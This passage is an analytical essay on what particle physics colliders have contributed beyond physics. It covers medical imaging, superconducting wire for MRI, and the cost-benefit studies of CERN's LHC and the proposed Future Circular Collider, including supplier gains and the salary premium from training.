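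American groups worked on PET before CERN did, although advocates sometimes list it among CERN's contributions to medicine. A team at Massachusetts General Hospital was using positrons to locate brain tumours in the early 1950s, and a group at Washington University in St Louis built the forerunner of the modern scanner in the mid-1970s. In 1977 Alan Jeavons and David Townsend at CERN made a PET image of a mouse with a gas-filled detector adapted from particle physics, but hospitals mostly chose scanners with solid crystals. Townsend made his larger contribution after leaving CERN, when he and the engineer Ronald Nutt combined PET with an ordinary X-ray scanner so that doctors could see which organ the PET signal came from.

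Particle physics also helped with the crystals used in PET scanners. The scanners were already using bismuth germanate in the late 1970s, before CERN's L3 experiment ordered about 11,000 crystals of it. An order of that size gave manufacturers practice and a reason to cut costs. But a better crystal, lutetium oxyorthosilicate, came from Schlumberger, an oil services company that wanted detectors to lower into wells.

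### Medipix and colour X-rays

The LHC's detectors have to pick out individual particles when bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second. One solution was to bond a sensor divided into tiny pixels to a chip with a separate circuit for every pixel. In the 1990s a group at CERN under Michael Campbell saw that the same arrangement could count X-rays one by one, and formed the Medipix collaboration with several universities to develop such chips.

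An ordinary X-ray detector adds up all the energy that reaches it, so the picture is in shades of grey. A Medipix chip sorts each X-ray into a range by its energy. Calcium, iodine and gold differ in how strongly they absorb each energy, so a computer can tell them apart and give each one a colour. Small pixels make this harder, because an X-ray that lands on the boundary between two of them leaves charge in both and looks like two weaker X-rays. The third generation of the chip adds up the charge in neighbouring pixels and assigns the total to the pixel with the largest share.

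MARS Bioimaging, a company in New Zealand, used Medipix chips to make the first colour X-ray images of a living person's body in 2018. But the first photon-counting scanner that American regulators cleared for general hospital use, in 2021, came from Siemens, which had developed its own detectors. Particle physicists can therefore reasonably claim credit for an early and influential version of the technology, but their claim to the scanners most patients are likely to encounter is much weaker. Medipix chips have done well in smaller markets, such as electron microscopes and radiation monitors for spacecraft.

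### Synchrotron light sources

A charged particle gives off light when a magnet bends its path. This is a nuisance for particle physicists, because an electron ring needs extra power to replace the lost energy. Engineers at General Electric first saw this light in 1947, through the glass wall of a small synchrotron. By the 1970s chemists and biologists were using X-rays from rings that physicists had built to collide particles, including one at SLAC in California. In 1981 Britain opened a ring at Daresbury built only to make X-rays.

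These X-ray beams are intense and narrow enough to reveal the arrangement of atoms in a tiny protein crystal, which helps drug designers find molecules that fit the protein. X-ray tubes can do some of the same work more slowly, and electron microscopes are now an alternative for larger proteins.

Light sources are a good example of a benefit that came from particle physics rather than nuclear physics. They depend on storage rings, which keep a beam circulating for hours and which physicists developed in the 1960s to collide particles. A modern light source costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but governments now build them for their own sake. Of 50 large accelerator projects in a 2017 survey that Vretenar cites, only a minority were for particle physics.

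### Whether colliders gave us MRI

Supporters of the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), a huge American accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993, often cited MRI as a benefit of earlier accelerators. Lawrence Cranberg called the claim false in *What cost the supercollider*, a letter in The Scientist. *Super Boondoggle* (Jeffreys, 1992), a paper arguing for cancellation, quotes the magnetic resonance pioneer Nicolaas Bloembergen as saying that such advances were "spin-offs of small-scale science and not of the SSC".

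Bloembergen was right about the imaging method. *Nuclear magnetic resonance in bulk matter* (Pake, 1993) recounts that Felix Bloch and Edward Purcell independently reported nuclear magnetic resonance in ordinary matter in 1946. Neither needed an accelerator. In 1973 Paul Lauterbur used the effect to make pictures of vials of water. *High-field superconductivity*, by Larbalestier, Fisk and colleagues, reports that the first scans of whole human bodies used ordinary electromagnets with fields of 0.2 tesla or less.

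The better claim is about the stronger magnets that followed. Superconducting wire carries current without resistance when it is very cold, so a magnet made from it needs power only for cooling. Berlincourt (2011), in *Niobium-Titanium*, estimates that MRI would otherwise cost about ten times as much. He and Richard Hake showed in 1962 that an alloy of niobium and titanium could carry large currents in strong fields, and he objects to histories that credit accelerator builders with the discovery. The two men worked for Atomics International, mainly under a government contract to study reactor materials. Berlincourt has a personal interest in the matter, but he readily credits accelerator builders and scanner makers with the leading part in the later engineering.

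The early wire was unreliable because the magnetic field inside a thick strand could suddenly shift and release enough heat to stop it superconducting. The solution was to divide the alloy into filaments less than a twentieth of a millimetre thick, embed them in copper and twist the wire like a rope. Lee and Strauss, in *Nb-Ti*, trace the first commercial wire of this kind to a British collaboration between the state electricity board, a metals company and the Rutherford Laboratory, which wanted to build a synchrotron. Oxford Instruments was using the wire by 1967. In 1979 it delivered the first superconducting magnets for whole-body scanners to hospitals in London and San Francisco.

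Fermilab began ordering superconductor in 1974 for the Tevatron, the first large accelerator with superconducting magnets. Judy Jackson described the orders in SLAC's *Beam Line* (1993). Paul Reardon, who had been the laboratory's business manager, asked for the alloy by the ton because he thought the supplier would otherwise never learn to make it in bulk. Fermilab sent wire makers kits of 2,100 alloy rods packed in copper, tested the wire they returned and rejected the worst. The early wire was very inconsistent, but by 1982 one of the makers, Intermagnetics General, was turning 150 kits at a time into highly uniform wire.

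Jackson reports that Fermilab had at one point bought 95 percent of all the niobium-titanium ever produced, and Lee and Strauss put the Tevatron's eventual share at 90 percent. The two figures are not independent, since Bruce Strauss worked on the Fermilab orders and helped draw the chart behind Jackson's figure, but nobody seems to dispute that Fermilab was by far the largest customer. Jackson concludes that physicists did not invent MRI but had the wire industry ready when it arrived.

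Carl Rosner, the president of Intermagnetics General, gave her a more mixed account. He said Fermilab had forced his company to learn fast but had taken away most of the profit by buying the alloy itself. This, he said, left American firms poorly placed to compete when the MRI market began to grow quickly. Bruce Chrisman of Fermilab replied that if the firms had been free to mark up the alloy, the Tevatron would have cost too much to build and there would have been no market.

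On a 1993 letters page headed *Judge SSC (and Other Basic Science) on Its Potential for Reward*, the physicist Daniel Kaplan called the Tevatron's effect on wire-making capacity "an essential step" towards commercial MRI. Rustum Roy, a materials scientist, replied that in most of Kaplan's examples particle physics had taken more from engineering than it gave back. The history of the wire partly supports Roy, because the method of packing the rods in Fermilab's kit came from a Westinghouse project to build electrical generators.

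"Essential" is too strong, because Oxford's magnets were in hospitals before the Tevatron was finished, and scanners need simpler wire than accelerators do. Sales of MRI magnets also rose from $10 million in 1982 to $110 million in 1984, which would have given manufacturers a strong reason to expand even without Fermilab. But that boom began just as Fermilab's orders were ending, so manufacturers with experience were available to meet the demand. The Tevatron may well have made good scanner magnets cheaper for a few years. If so, it can be credited with the savings on magnets over those years, which are a very small part of the value of MRI.

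MRI scanners have since become the wire industry's main market, and demand for them sustains the companies that today's accelerator builders buy from. CERN Courier reports that in 2013 MRI accounted for about €3.5 billion of the market for superconducting products, and large laboratories for just under €1 billion.

### What recent colliders have added

The spinoff argument is weak for most of the accelerators in use. According to Physics Today's *The beam business*, the technology in most modern industrial accelerators dates from physics research in the 1930s. The linacs that treat cancer with X-rays owe a great deal to wartime radar. Even in the 1930s, medical use was not entirely a byproduct of physics research, since medical foundations helped pay for Lawrence's cyclotrons.

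Hospitals and factories need nearly the opposite of a collider. Mondelaers lists their requirements: energies below 50 million electronvolts (the LHC reaches 7 trillion), a machine that fits in a room, a small crew and a low price. They often need up to a million times more beam current than a research machine provides, and care less about its precision. A defender could reply that the nuclear physicists of the 1930s were also building the most powerful accelerators of their day, so today's might prove just as useful in time. But Lawrence's first cyclotron fitted in the palm of a hand, and a new collider costs billions.

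Recent colliders have contributed more to medicine and industry through their supporting technology, such as Medipix and simulation software, than through their high beam energies. Physicists wrote a program called Geant4 to simulate how particles pass through the LHC's detectors, and medical physicists now use it to calculate how a proton beam will deposit its dose in a patient.

FLASH radiotherapy may become a third. It delivers the dose in a fraction of a second instead of several minutes. In 2014, French researchers reported that it controlled tumours in mice as well as ordinary treatment did, with less damage to the lungs, for reasons that remain unclear. In a trial in Cincinnati, reported in 2022, doctors gave FLASH with protons to ten patients who had painful cancer in the bones of their limbs. The pain eased at 8 of the 12 treated sites, roughly the rate expected from normal radiotherapy.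 The trial showed that a hospital could deliver the treatment, but it had no comparison group, so it could not show whether FLASH spares healthy human tissue.

The electrons from a hospital linac reach only a few centimetres into the body. CERN and Lausanne University Hospital have therefore been designing a compact machine that would give electrons 100 to 200 million electronvolts, enough to reach deep tumours. The machine uses accelerating structures that CERN developed for the Compact Linear Collider, which has never been built. If FLASH succeeds, particle physicists will deserve some credit for their research on that collider.

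Magnets are the closest comparison with the Tevatron. *The Muon Collider* (2025), a plan for research towards a new kind of collider, includes the hope that magnets made from newer superconductors will make MRI cheaper to run and shrink the heavy structures that aim proton beams at patients. It also acknowledges that the advanced superconductors physicists have developed since niobium-titanium have not yet found a "killer application comparable to MRI".

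## Cost-benefit studies of CERN's colliders and their suppliers

Studying individual spinoffs, such as a magnet or a scanner, gives little idea whether a collider's byproducts are worth as much as the machine cost. Economists at the University of Milan have spent more than a decade trying to estimate their total value for CERN. *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider* (Florio, Forte and Sirtori, 2016) estimated that the LHC's benefits would exceed its costs by €2.9 billion. Unlike NASA's impact studies, it counts the spending as a cost.

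### How the model prices a collider

The €2.9 billion is a net present value: benefits minus costs, adjusted for when they occur. Florio and colleagues used a discount rate of 3 percent a year and took 2013 as the base year:

net present value = sum over all years of (benefits − costs) ÷ 1.03^(years after 2013)

By this formula, €100 spent in 1993, when work on the LHC began, counts as €181. A student who left CERN in 2025 might still be working in 2065, and €100 of extra pay in that year counts as about €22.

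The collider's costs from 1993 to 2025 come to €13.5 billion. Florio and colleagues estimated its benefits by working out who gains from it and what each gain is worth.

Scientists benefit by publishing papers. In the model, a paper by the LHC's own scientists is worth what it cost to produce, which is mostly their pay. The pay and the papers therefore cancel out, and neither appears in the totals. The only value counted for these papers is the small benefit to other scientists who cite or download them.

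Students and young researchers gain skills. Florio and colleagues expected there to be nearly 36,800 of them by 2025 and estimated, largely from a survey, that these skills would raise each person's pay by about 12 percent over a 40-year career.

Suppliers gain when something they learned from CERN helps them sell to other customers. Their profit on the CERN order itself doesn't count, because it is part of the collider's cost. For every €100 of high-tech orders from CERN, the model assumes €300 of extra sales elsewhere. At an average profit margin of 13.1 percent, that is a benefit of about €39.

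Other organisations also benefit from free software. ROOT, a data analysis program, saves each user outside physics about €1,500 a year on commercial software. Geant4, a particle simulation program, saves organisations the cost of writing their own simulation software.

The model also includes benefits to the public. It values a visit to CERN by what visitors spend on getting there, including their time, and a news story by the time people spend on it. If half a billion people spend two minutes on a story and their time is worth €17 an hour, the story is worth about €280 million.

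Finally, people who never visit CERN may still value its research. Economists call this a non-use value and also estimate it for wildernesses that few people will see. Florio and colleagues asked 1,027 university students in Italy, France, Spain and Britain whether they would give nothing, 50 cents, €1 or €2 a year for 30 years towards the LHC's research. About 73 percent offered something. The model applies these answers to adults with a higher education and sets everyone else's contribution at zero.

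| Benefit | Value | Share of benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Training of students and young researchers | €5.5 billion | 34% |
| Free software | €3.3 billion | 20% |
| Non-use value | €3.2 billion | 20% |
| Visits, news and websites | €2.1 billion | 13% |
| Suppliers' extra profits | €2.0 billion | 12% |
| Papers | €0.3 billion | 2% |

The table omits practical uses of the LHC's discoveries because Florio and colleagues set their value to zero in the model. Like the Office of Technology Assessment, they think nobody can predict such uses, so they check whether the other benefits cover the cost.

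### Where the 90 percent comes from

Many of the inputs are uncertain, so Florio and colleagues gave 19 of them a range of possible values. For example, they expected ROOT to have 55,000 users outside physics by 2025, but allowed for 20 percent more or fewer. They then calculated the net present value 10,000 times, each time with randomly picked values for these inputs. The average was €2.9 billion, or €1.20 of benefits for each euro of cost. Fewer than 9 percent of the results were negative, which is the basis for saying that the LHC has about a 90 percent chance of being worth its cost.

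That probability reflects only the uncertainties entered into the model as ranges. The value of Geant4 could vary by 30 percent, but all 10,000 calculations used the same assumption that its users would otherwise have written their own programs. If an assumption like that is wrong, the true probability could be far from 90 percent.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The surplus is only about a fifth of the cost, so one change can remove most or all of it. The table below applies simple changes to the published averages, one at a time.

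| Change | Surplus |
|---|---|
| None | €2.9 billion |
| Leave out the non-use value | −€0.3 billion |
| Discount the non-use value at 3 percent a year | €1.8 billion |
| Leave out Geant4 | about €0.1 billion |
| Halve the gain in pay from training | about €0.2 billion |
| Use a later estimate of ROOT's value | €3.9 to €4.3 billion |

The Geant4 figure is the hardest to accept. Florio and colleagues put the avoided cost at €2.8 billion, 80 times the €35 million spent on writing the program by 2013. They identified about fifty research centres, space agencies and firms that used Geant4 and estimated what each had saved. This assumes that most of them would have worked separately without Geant4. But 38 of them had helped to develop it, so they might well have cooperated on a substitute. The estimate also leaves out the many hospitals that use the program, though a shared substitute could have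 served them too.

ROOT has a similar problem, because some of its users could have switched to R, a statistics program that is also free. In a 2019 talk, *Social Cost-Benefit Analysis of Research Infrastructures*, Florio presented a new estimate of €1.7 billion to €2.1 billion, up from €0.7 billion, based on how much time ROOT had saved compared with the alternatives, according to about 200 users. This method is better because it allows for free alternatives, but it depends on users' guesses about their own time, and Florio's slides also label the total number of users a guess.

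The non-use value is larger than the whole surplus. Florio and colleagues added up 30 years of payments without discounting them, arguing that the value exists at a single moment. But the students were asked about yearly payments, and €2 in 30 years is worth less than €2 now.

A later survey of about 1,000 French taxpayers is more representative. Florio reported that they were willing to pay an average of €4 a year for a new accelerator, compared with the €2.70 in tax that each French citizen was paying for CERN. But the participants had first read two pages and watched a video about CERN, and they read in the questionnaire that the accelerator "will make discoveries", which nobody can promise. The questionnaire also didn't mention other uses for the €4, such as a telescope or cancer research.

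The value of people's attention depends on what they would have done otherwise. Someone who spent two minutes on the Higgs boson in 2012 would probably have spent them on other news. In the later estimates Florio presented, YouTube views made up 80 percent of the value of CERN's outreach, and those viewers would usually have watched another video instead.

Cancelling scientists' pay against the value of their papers leaves a large cost out of the result. About 10,000 scientists work on the LHC's experiments at any one time. At a hypothetical €50,000 a year each, they would cost €5 billion over ten years. If their papers were worth less than about two-fifths of that, the surplus would disappear. Valuing the papers at cost assumes part of the answer to whether the research is worth its cost, although statisticians often value public services this way when there is no market price.

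Florio and colleagues reply to these doubts by pointing out how cautious they were elsewhere. They set the value of discoveries' practical uses to zero, assumed that people without a degree would pay nothing, and allowed for no major discovery after the Higgs boson. The practical uses alone could outweigh all the errors in the other direction. But the study also leaves out some costs, such as dismantling the collider and the economic harm done by raising taxes. They say the benefits would still exceed the costs after a normal allowance for taxes, and also if the LHC were charged up to 75 percent of CERN's overheads. However, caution about some benefits doesn't make the other estimates more accurate, and without the Geant4 estimate the project roughly breaks even.

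A research programme of the European Investment Bank, not CERN, funded the study. The bank lends to large public projects and has an interest in methods for assessing them. However, Stefano Forte is a particle physicist, and CERN staff supplied much of the data and many of the expert judgements.

### What CERN's orders did for its suppliers

The assumption that €100 of orders leads to €300 of other sales comes from surveys in which CERN's suppliers estimated their own gains. Two years later, Florio, Forte and Sirtori co-wrote a paper that criticised such surveys because the firms that respond may not be typical and managers' memories and judgement are unreliable. That paper, *The economic impact of technological procurement for large-scale research infrastructures* (Castelnovo, Florio and colleagues, 2018), used company accounts instead.

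CERN gave the researchers its records of LHC orders from 1995 to 2008, which covered 1,296 suppliers. They found usable accounts for about 360. Swiss firms, 30 percent of the original list, dropped out because they don't have to publish accounts, and more than half of the remaining firms were French.

CERN, like NASA, may have picked the more capable firms, so Castelnovo and colleagues compared each firm before and after its first order. Because first orders came in different years, the researchers could also use firms that had not yet received one to account for changes that affected all firms, such as a recession. After their first order, firms invested more in intangible assets (which include research and development), filed more patents, and had higher sales per employee and higher profits.

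This method removes the effect of any advantage that stays the same over time, such as good management, but not the effect of changes that happen around the time of the order. A firm that hired a strong engineering team in 1999 might win a CERN contract in 2000 and then grow quickly, with the team responsible for both. Castelnovo and colleagues call their result a correlation in their abstract, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

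They also analyzed high-tech suppliers separately from the rest. If firms benefit only from having a prestigious customer, a supplier of ordinary cable should gain as much as one that helped design a magnet. Operating profits rose clearly only among the high-tech firms, which suggests that they learned something. The results for profit margins fit this explanation less well. The estimated gain was 0.6 percentage points for high-tech firms and 1.3 for the others, though the estimate for the others was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

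The estimated effects are also suspiciously large in euros. In one version, firms' revenue grew on average by €31 million a year more after their first order, although the median revenue in the sample was €11 million. A few very large companies must account for most of that average, so it is a poor guide to the typical supplier.

Other studies have compared suppliers with firms that did not get orders. Centro Rossi-Doria's *Gauging the economic impact of CERN technological procurement* (2017) describes one in which suppliers did better than a control group of potential suppliers. The comparison is fairly good because the potential suppliers presumably wanted CERN's business too, but CERN still chose between them. *Procurement in Big Science Centres*, an analysis of firms that registered to work on the LHC, found that their technology strongly affected who got orders, as did CERN's rules for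 sharing contracts among its member states. Those rules might offer a better test, because a firm that wins an order thanks to its nationality is less likely to have been the best candidate.

*Assessment of the socio-economic benefits of CERN activities* (Rosemberg, Brown and colleagues, 2026), by the consultancies Technopolis and CSIL, is the largest recent comparison. It matched 815 firms that received their first CERN order between 2016 and 2024 with firms of the same country, industry, type and size that had never supplied CERN. Within five years, the suppliers had gained 14 percent in turnover, 13 percent in employment and 15 percent in their stock of patents, relative to the matched firms.

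Rosemberg and colleagues attribute these gains to CERN, but they did not match firms on prior growth. A firm already expanding is more likely to look for new customers, including CERN. The timing gives some support to both explanations. Patents rose only after about four years, which is how long new knowledge might take to produce them. Intangible assets rose within a year, which is quick for an effect of CERN and could mean the firms were already investing.

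Turnover and employment grew by almost the same percentage, so sales per worker hardly changed. Kantor and Whalley found a similar pattern among Apollo's contractors.

A supplier's gain may not be a gain to society. In a 2024 survey of CERN's suppliers, 54 percent said they had entered new markets, which Rosemberg and colleagues attribute mainly to the prestige of having CERN as a customer. If that prestige wins a firm a contract that a competitor would otherwise have had, the competitor's loss offsets much of the gain. The LHC model includes the winner's extra profit without subtracting the competitor's loss. Society does gain when the supplier offers something better or cheaper because of what it learned. In a survey of 669 suppliers, Florio, Giunta and colleagues (2018, *Big science, learning and innovation*) found that firms did better when they worked closely with CERN, which is where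 learning seems most likely.

Rosemberg and colleagues also report that CERN's purchases, which averaged 543 million Swiss francs a year, generate about 680 million francs of value added. That figure comes from an input-output model, so spending the same amount on a useless construction project could have produced a similar result.

### The upgrade and the Future Circular Collider

The Milan economists next studied an upgrade that will give the LHC up to ten times as many collisions. Andrea Bastianin and Massimo Florio compared the upgrade with keeping the existing collider running under ordinary maintenance until the end of its life. This comparison is closer to the decision a funder faces than the original LHC study was, because it isolates the effect of the additional money. They found about 1.7 francs of extra benefits for each extra franc of cost, and training accounted for 40 percent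 of the benefits. In 2018 they put the chance of a positive net present value at 94 percent, though a later summary of the work implies 87 percent.

CERN's web page *Society benefits from investing in particle physics* rounds the return up to 1.8 francs, gives the cost of the upgrade as 2.9 billion francs, and gives 2025 as the expected arrival date of the improved collider. CERN has only now shut down the LHC for the work. At a discount rate of 3 percent, each year of delay reduces the value of the benefits by about 3 percent.

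The next proposed collider, the Future Circular Collider (FCC), is much larger. It would occupy a new tunnel about 91 kilometres long, which would first house a machine that collides electrons and positrons and later perhaps one that collides protons. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (Benedikt, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) estimates a net present value of about 4 billion francs and a benefit-cost ratio of 1.20. These figures imply costs of around 20 billion francs. If costs rose by a fifth and benefits stayed the same, the surplus would disappear.

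The ratio is the same as the LHC's but less certain. When Florio and colleagues did their calculations, CERN had already built the LHC, and only about €2 billion of its €13.5 billion cost was still to come. Nearly all the FCC's costs and benefits are forecasts, and the people making them are also closer to the project. The European Union helped pay for the study of the FCC's economic effects, but that work was part of a feasibility study led by CERN, and Florio contributed to the report.

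CERN uses these results to argue for the new collider. A brochure says that the FCC has a positive net present value "even under conservative assumptions", and that surveys show people value it at more than its yearly cost. On its FCC website, CERN asks taxpayers to give up one coffee a year and says that each euro returns €1.20 for the LHC upgrade and €1.80 for the FCC. The studies found roughly the reverse. CERN may have swapped the two figures or used an older estimate, but either way the page makes the FCC, which still needs money, look like the better investment.

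The Technopolis and CSIL study deals with CERN's past, but its monitoring committee included a representative of the FCC project along with other CERN staff. In June, CERN (2026) presented the results, including the growth of its suppliers, as evidence of its value to society.

As of December 2026, nobody has committed the money to build the FCC. In May, Feresin wrote in *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* (2026) that the scientific case was settled but the funding was not. The physicist Florencia Canelli supports the scientific case, but in July she wrote in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* (2026) that construction was "far from guaranteed". In late October, WinFuture reported in *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) that CERN faced difficult negotiations over the cost of about €16 billion.

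### Whether the money could do more elsewhere

With a discount rate of 3 percent, a positive net present value means that a project beats an investment returning 3 percent a year. The LHC did so, with a rate of return of 4.7 percent, but the calculation doesn't compare it with other projects. If another research programme had also cost €13.5 billion but had a net present value of €6 billion, choosing the LHC instead would have left society €3.1 billion worse off.

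Other research may well have a higher return. Mansfield estimated 28 percent a year for academic research. Comparing the two figures puts the LHC at a disadvantage, because his includes the value of new products based on the research, which the LHC study sets to zero. But advocates who rely on the measured benefits alone have to defend a return of 4.7 percent and show that funding training or software directly would not produce more of the same benefits.

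Training, software and suppliers' profits make up about two-thirds of the measured benefits, and they would have been much the same if the LHC had never found the Higgs boson. The method therefore can't help a government choose between a collider likely to transform physics and one likely to find nothing.

Florio and colleagues say that funding decisions should also depend on the scientific case and on strategic and ethical considerations. Their results are more useful as an estimate of the physics' net cost after counting its byproducts. Without the non-use value, the LHC's benefits come to €13.2 billion, so on their figures the research cost society about €0.3 billion. If the true benefits were half as large, the net cost would be about €6.9 billion, and the case for the LHC would depend on whether the knowledge was worth that much.

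## Trained scientists and engineers as a byproduct

Training was the largest benefit in the Milan economists' model of the LHC, at €5.5 billion, and CERN calls people "often the most vital tool" for passing on its know-how. Proponents argue that most people who train on a big physics or space project later take their skills to other work, so that a software company or a hospital, for example, employs a good programmer whose training was paid for by the physics budget.

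Trained people are a more dependable byproduct than inventions, because students train at a large collider every year, whatever physicists discover there. It is hard to estimate how much better off these students and their employers are than they would have been without the collider.

### Where CERN's people go

In a field that isn't growing, most doctoral students have to leave. A professor who supervises ten over a career needs only one successor, so the other nine must find work in another science or outside research.

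Surveys give conflicting figures, partly because people who stay are easier to reach. CERN Courier's *Growing the high-energy network* (2020) reports that most alumni remain in research. Five years later, according to Rosemberg and colleagues, only 26 percent of CERN's alumni network members worked in research or education, while 23 percent worked in computing and 4 percent in banking and finance. Some members still work at CERN, but the network probably appeals most to people who have left or expect to leave.

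*Study on the career trajectories of people with a working experience* (Bianchin, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger survey of people who had worked on CERN's experiments. Of the 2,692 people who replied, 757 had left particle physics. Of these, 58 percent were employees in the private sector and 28 percent worked in the public sector, about half of them in universities. In the private sector, 36 percent worked in information technology, and 11 or 12 percent each in finance, high-tech companies and consulting. The most common job title was software engineer. The leavers most often chose programming, working in an international group and data analysis as the skills from CERN that had mattered in their new jobs.

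Many of those who left had not planned to. Asked why they left, and allowed to give several reasons, 43 percent said the path to a permanent job in physics was too insecure, and 24 percent said they had failed to find one. Only 20 to 30 percent of the people contacted replied, and Bianchin and colleagues warn that the results may not be representative.

### From a premium to €5.5 billion

Economists value this training by estimating a salary premium, the extra lifetime pay attributed to training in a research programme. Florio and colleagues based theirs on a survey of 384 current and former LHC students and post-docs in 2014 and 2015. Those who already had jobs thought they earned 9.3 percent more, on average, because of the LHC. Florio and colleagues added 2.5 percentage points, for a total of 11.8 percent, because 14 percent of the former students had moved from research into sectors that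 paid 13 to 18 percent more.

The step from there to a total is short. At a discount rate of 3 percent, €1 a year for 40 years is worth €23.10 at the start of a career, so:

value per person = yearly pay × premium × 23.1

For a hypothetical salary of €60,000, this gives 60,000 × 0.118 × 23.1, or about €164,000. Multiplying by the 36,800 people Florio and colleagues expected the LHC to train gives €6.0 billion. Their figure of €5.5 billion comes from a more detailed version of the same calculation, in which pay rises with experience and differs between sectors. They used US pay levels, which probably makes the total too high, because most of the people surveyed were European and researchers generally earn less in Europe.

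The extra 2.5 points are hard to defend. A physicist who leaves for a bank earns more because banks pay more, and might have gone there straight from university. Some respondents had probably already included that gain in the 9.3 percent, so the model may count part of it twice.

### Why later estimates are lower

The wording of the survey also pushed the premium up. In the questionnaire, reprinted in *A “LHC Premium” for Early Career Researchers?* (Camporesi, Catalano and colleagues, 2016), respondents compared their pay with that of "somebody who has not been accepted" at CERN, which encouraged them to credit CERN for the effect of whatever had got them accepted. The lowest possible answer was 0 percent, so nobody could report earning less than the person they had in mind. Some must have earned less, if only because physics pays badly.

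A 2025 survey of CERN alumni asked them to compare their salaries with those of peers who had a similar education, and included "it is lower" as a possible answer. Rosemberg and colleagues report that the average premium was 4 percent, with a range of 2 to 6 percent, and that respondents expected it to reach 5 percent in the long run. They also report a premium of €3,700 to €7,800 a year. Those amounts would be 4 percent of salaries of roughly €90,000 to €195,000, so either the alumni are very well paid or the highest earners reported the largest premiums.

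Camporesi and colleagues used 318 replies from the earlier survey to estimate a salary premium of 5 to 12 percent, but their calculation doesn't support it. They found that each extra month at the LHC raised a person's chance of expecting to finish their career on more than €60,000 by 0.27 percentage points. Over an average stay of about 44 months, that comes to 12 points, which they report as a 12 percent premium. But the 12 points measure how much more likely people are to expect a salary above €60,000, not how much more they would earn, which could be €1,000 or €50,000. STFC (2022) also uses 12 percent, for young British researchers, and puts their extra wages at £489 million over ten years.

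The best estimate so far comes from Delugas, Giffoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Human Capital Accumulation at Research Infrastructures*. They used an earnings equation, which labour economists have applied to schooling since the 1970s. In its basic form, it is:

log of pay = a + b × years of schooling + c × years of work + d × (years of work)² + e × training

The equation separates the effect of training from the effects of a longer education or more experience. It includes a squared term because pay usually rises more slowly later in a career, which makes d negative. Because the equation uses the logarithm of pay, a value of 0.07 for e means that training raises pay by about 7 percent. Delugas and colleagues found this average effect, with a range of 2 to 10 percent, for an average of 3.4 years at CERN.

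Whether the LHC passes its cost-benefit test depends on the premium chosen. The table changes only the model's training benefit, scaling it from the original estimate.

| Source of premium | Premium | Training benefit | LHC surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florio and colleagues | 11.8% | €5.5 billion | €2.9 billion |
| Delugas and colleagues | 7% | €3.3 billion | €0.7 billion |
| Rosemberg and colleagues, long run | 5% | €2.3 billion | −€0.3 billion |

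### Talent or training

Even 7 percent may be too high, because people who train at CERN are not a random sample of physicists. Suppose two graduates have the same degree and experience, but one is more ambitious. She goes to CERN and later earns 7 percent more, but she would have earned that much without CERN. Because the earnings equation has no term for ambition, the whole difference appears as an effect of CERN. Delugas and colleagues acknowledge that this problem generally leads economists to overestimate the return to training.

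CERN can be selective. In 2024 almost 19,000 people applied for its staff positions and it hired 167. Most students instead come through their universities, which have also selected them.

A second possibility is that employers pay for CERN's name. One candidate's gain is then mostly another's loss, as with suppliers that win orders through CERN's prestige. Delugas and colleagues conclude that skills matter more than reputation, because pay was higher among those who had gained skills such as software development and data analysis. Camporesi and colleagues argue similarly that the benefit would not grow with the length of stay if it came only from reputation. Neither argument accounts for talent. Research groups tend to keep their best people longest, so a long stay can be a sign of ability. Quick learners would also gain more skills and earn more wherever they trained. A project on the Future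 Circular Collider funded the study by Delugas and colleagues, and one of the study's four authors works at CERN.

Florio and colleagues wrote that they would ideally have had a control group of people who had not been at the LHC, but that this was impossible at the time because most of the students had arrived after 2008 and had barely started their careers. That reason no longer applies. The most convincing control group would be applicants CERN nearly accepted. If a selection committee ranks 200 candidates for 100 places, numbers 95 and 105 are probably about equally good, and which one gets in is close to chance. Comparing the tax records of people just above and just below the line, ten or fifteen years later, would remove most of the difference in talent. It would show what CERN added compared with wherever the others went, though not how much of that came from skill and how much from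 reputation. Delugas and colleagues leave studies of this kind to future research.

### Whether a programme adds scientists

Even if the premium is real, it doesn't show that a programme increases a country's supply of scientists. The programme may only draw them away from other useful work, as Apollo seems to have done with inventors in the 1960s.

The LHC model includes no cost for researchers' time beyond their pay. Yet by its own figures, people at the start of their careers could have earned about 13 percent more outside research. For someone earning €60,000, that comes to about €27,000 over 3.4 years. With a 7 percent premium, the later gain is worth €97,000, so more than a quarter of it only replaces pay the person gave up. The survey behind the model included a question about what people would have done without the LHC, with options such as another laboratory, industry or finance,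 but Camporesi and colleagues did not use the answers in their analysis of salaries.

Advocates of big projects argue that the projects inspire children to become scientists and engineers who would otherwise have chosen other careers. Apollo is the usual example. American universities awarded roughly three times as many physics doctorates in 1970 as in 1960, which fits the claim. But Congress had begun paying for science students in 1958, in response to Sputnik and three years before Kennedy proposed the Moon landing, and college enrolment was also rising quickly. The national trend alone therefore can't show how much of the increase was due to Apollo. A better test would be whether children with more exposure to the space programme, such as those living near a new NASA centre, were more likely to study science than similar children elsewhere.

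The cancellation of the SSC in October 1993 is a test in the other direction, because physicists lost the project for reasons that had little to do with their ability. *Risks and Benefits of Building the Superconducting Super Collider* (Webre, 1988) had predicted that American particle physicists would not be short of work if Congress delayed the machine, since two new instruments had just started up. That seems to have been right for established scientists. Four months after the vote, Hsu reported in The Harvard Crimson article *Supercollider's Cancellation Changes Physicists' Lives* that most of the Harvard professors involved had gone back to other projects, although the university had laid off two engineers. Anthony Mann of Tufts University, who had worked on the SSC full-time, planned to switch to physics that didn't need an accelerator.

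Younger physicists had a harder time. Hsu reports that many recent PhD graduates had to take jobs on Wall Street, where, Mann said, "the training carries over amazingly readily".

Mann's remark supports the claim that physics teaches useful skills, but it also means that other employers did without these people while they were doing physics. Their pay on Wall Street is a poor measure of what they added there, since some trading profits are simply other traders' losses. The SSC would have kept some of them in physics, so if training is the benefit, cancelling the project sped up the spread of their skills to other industries. People who reject that conclusion presumably value the physics more than the training.

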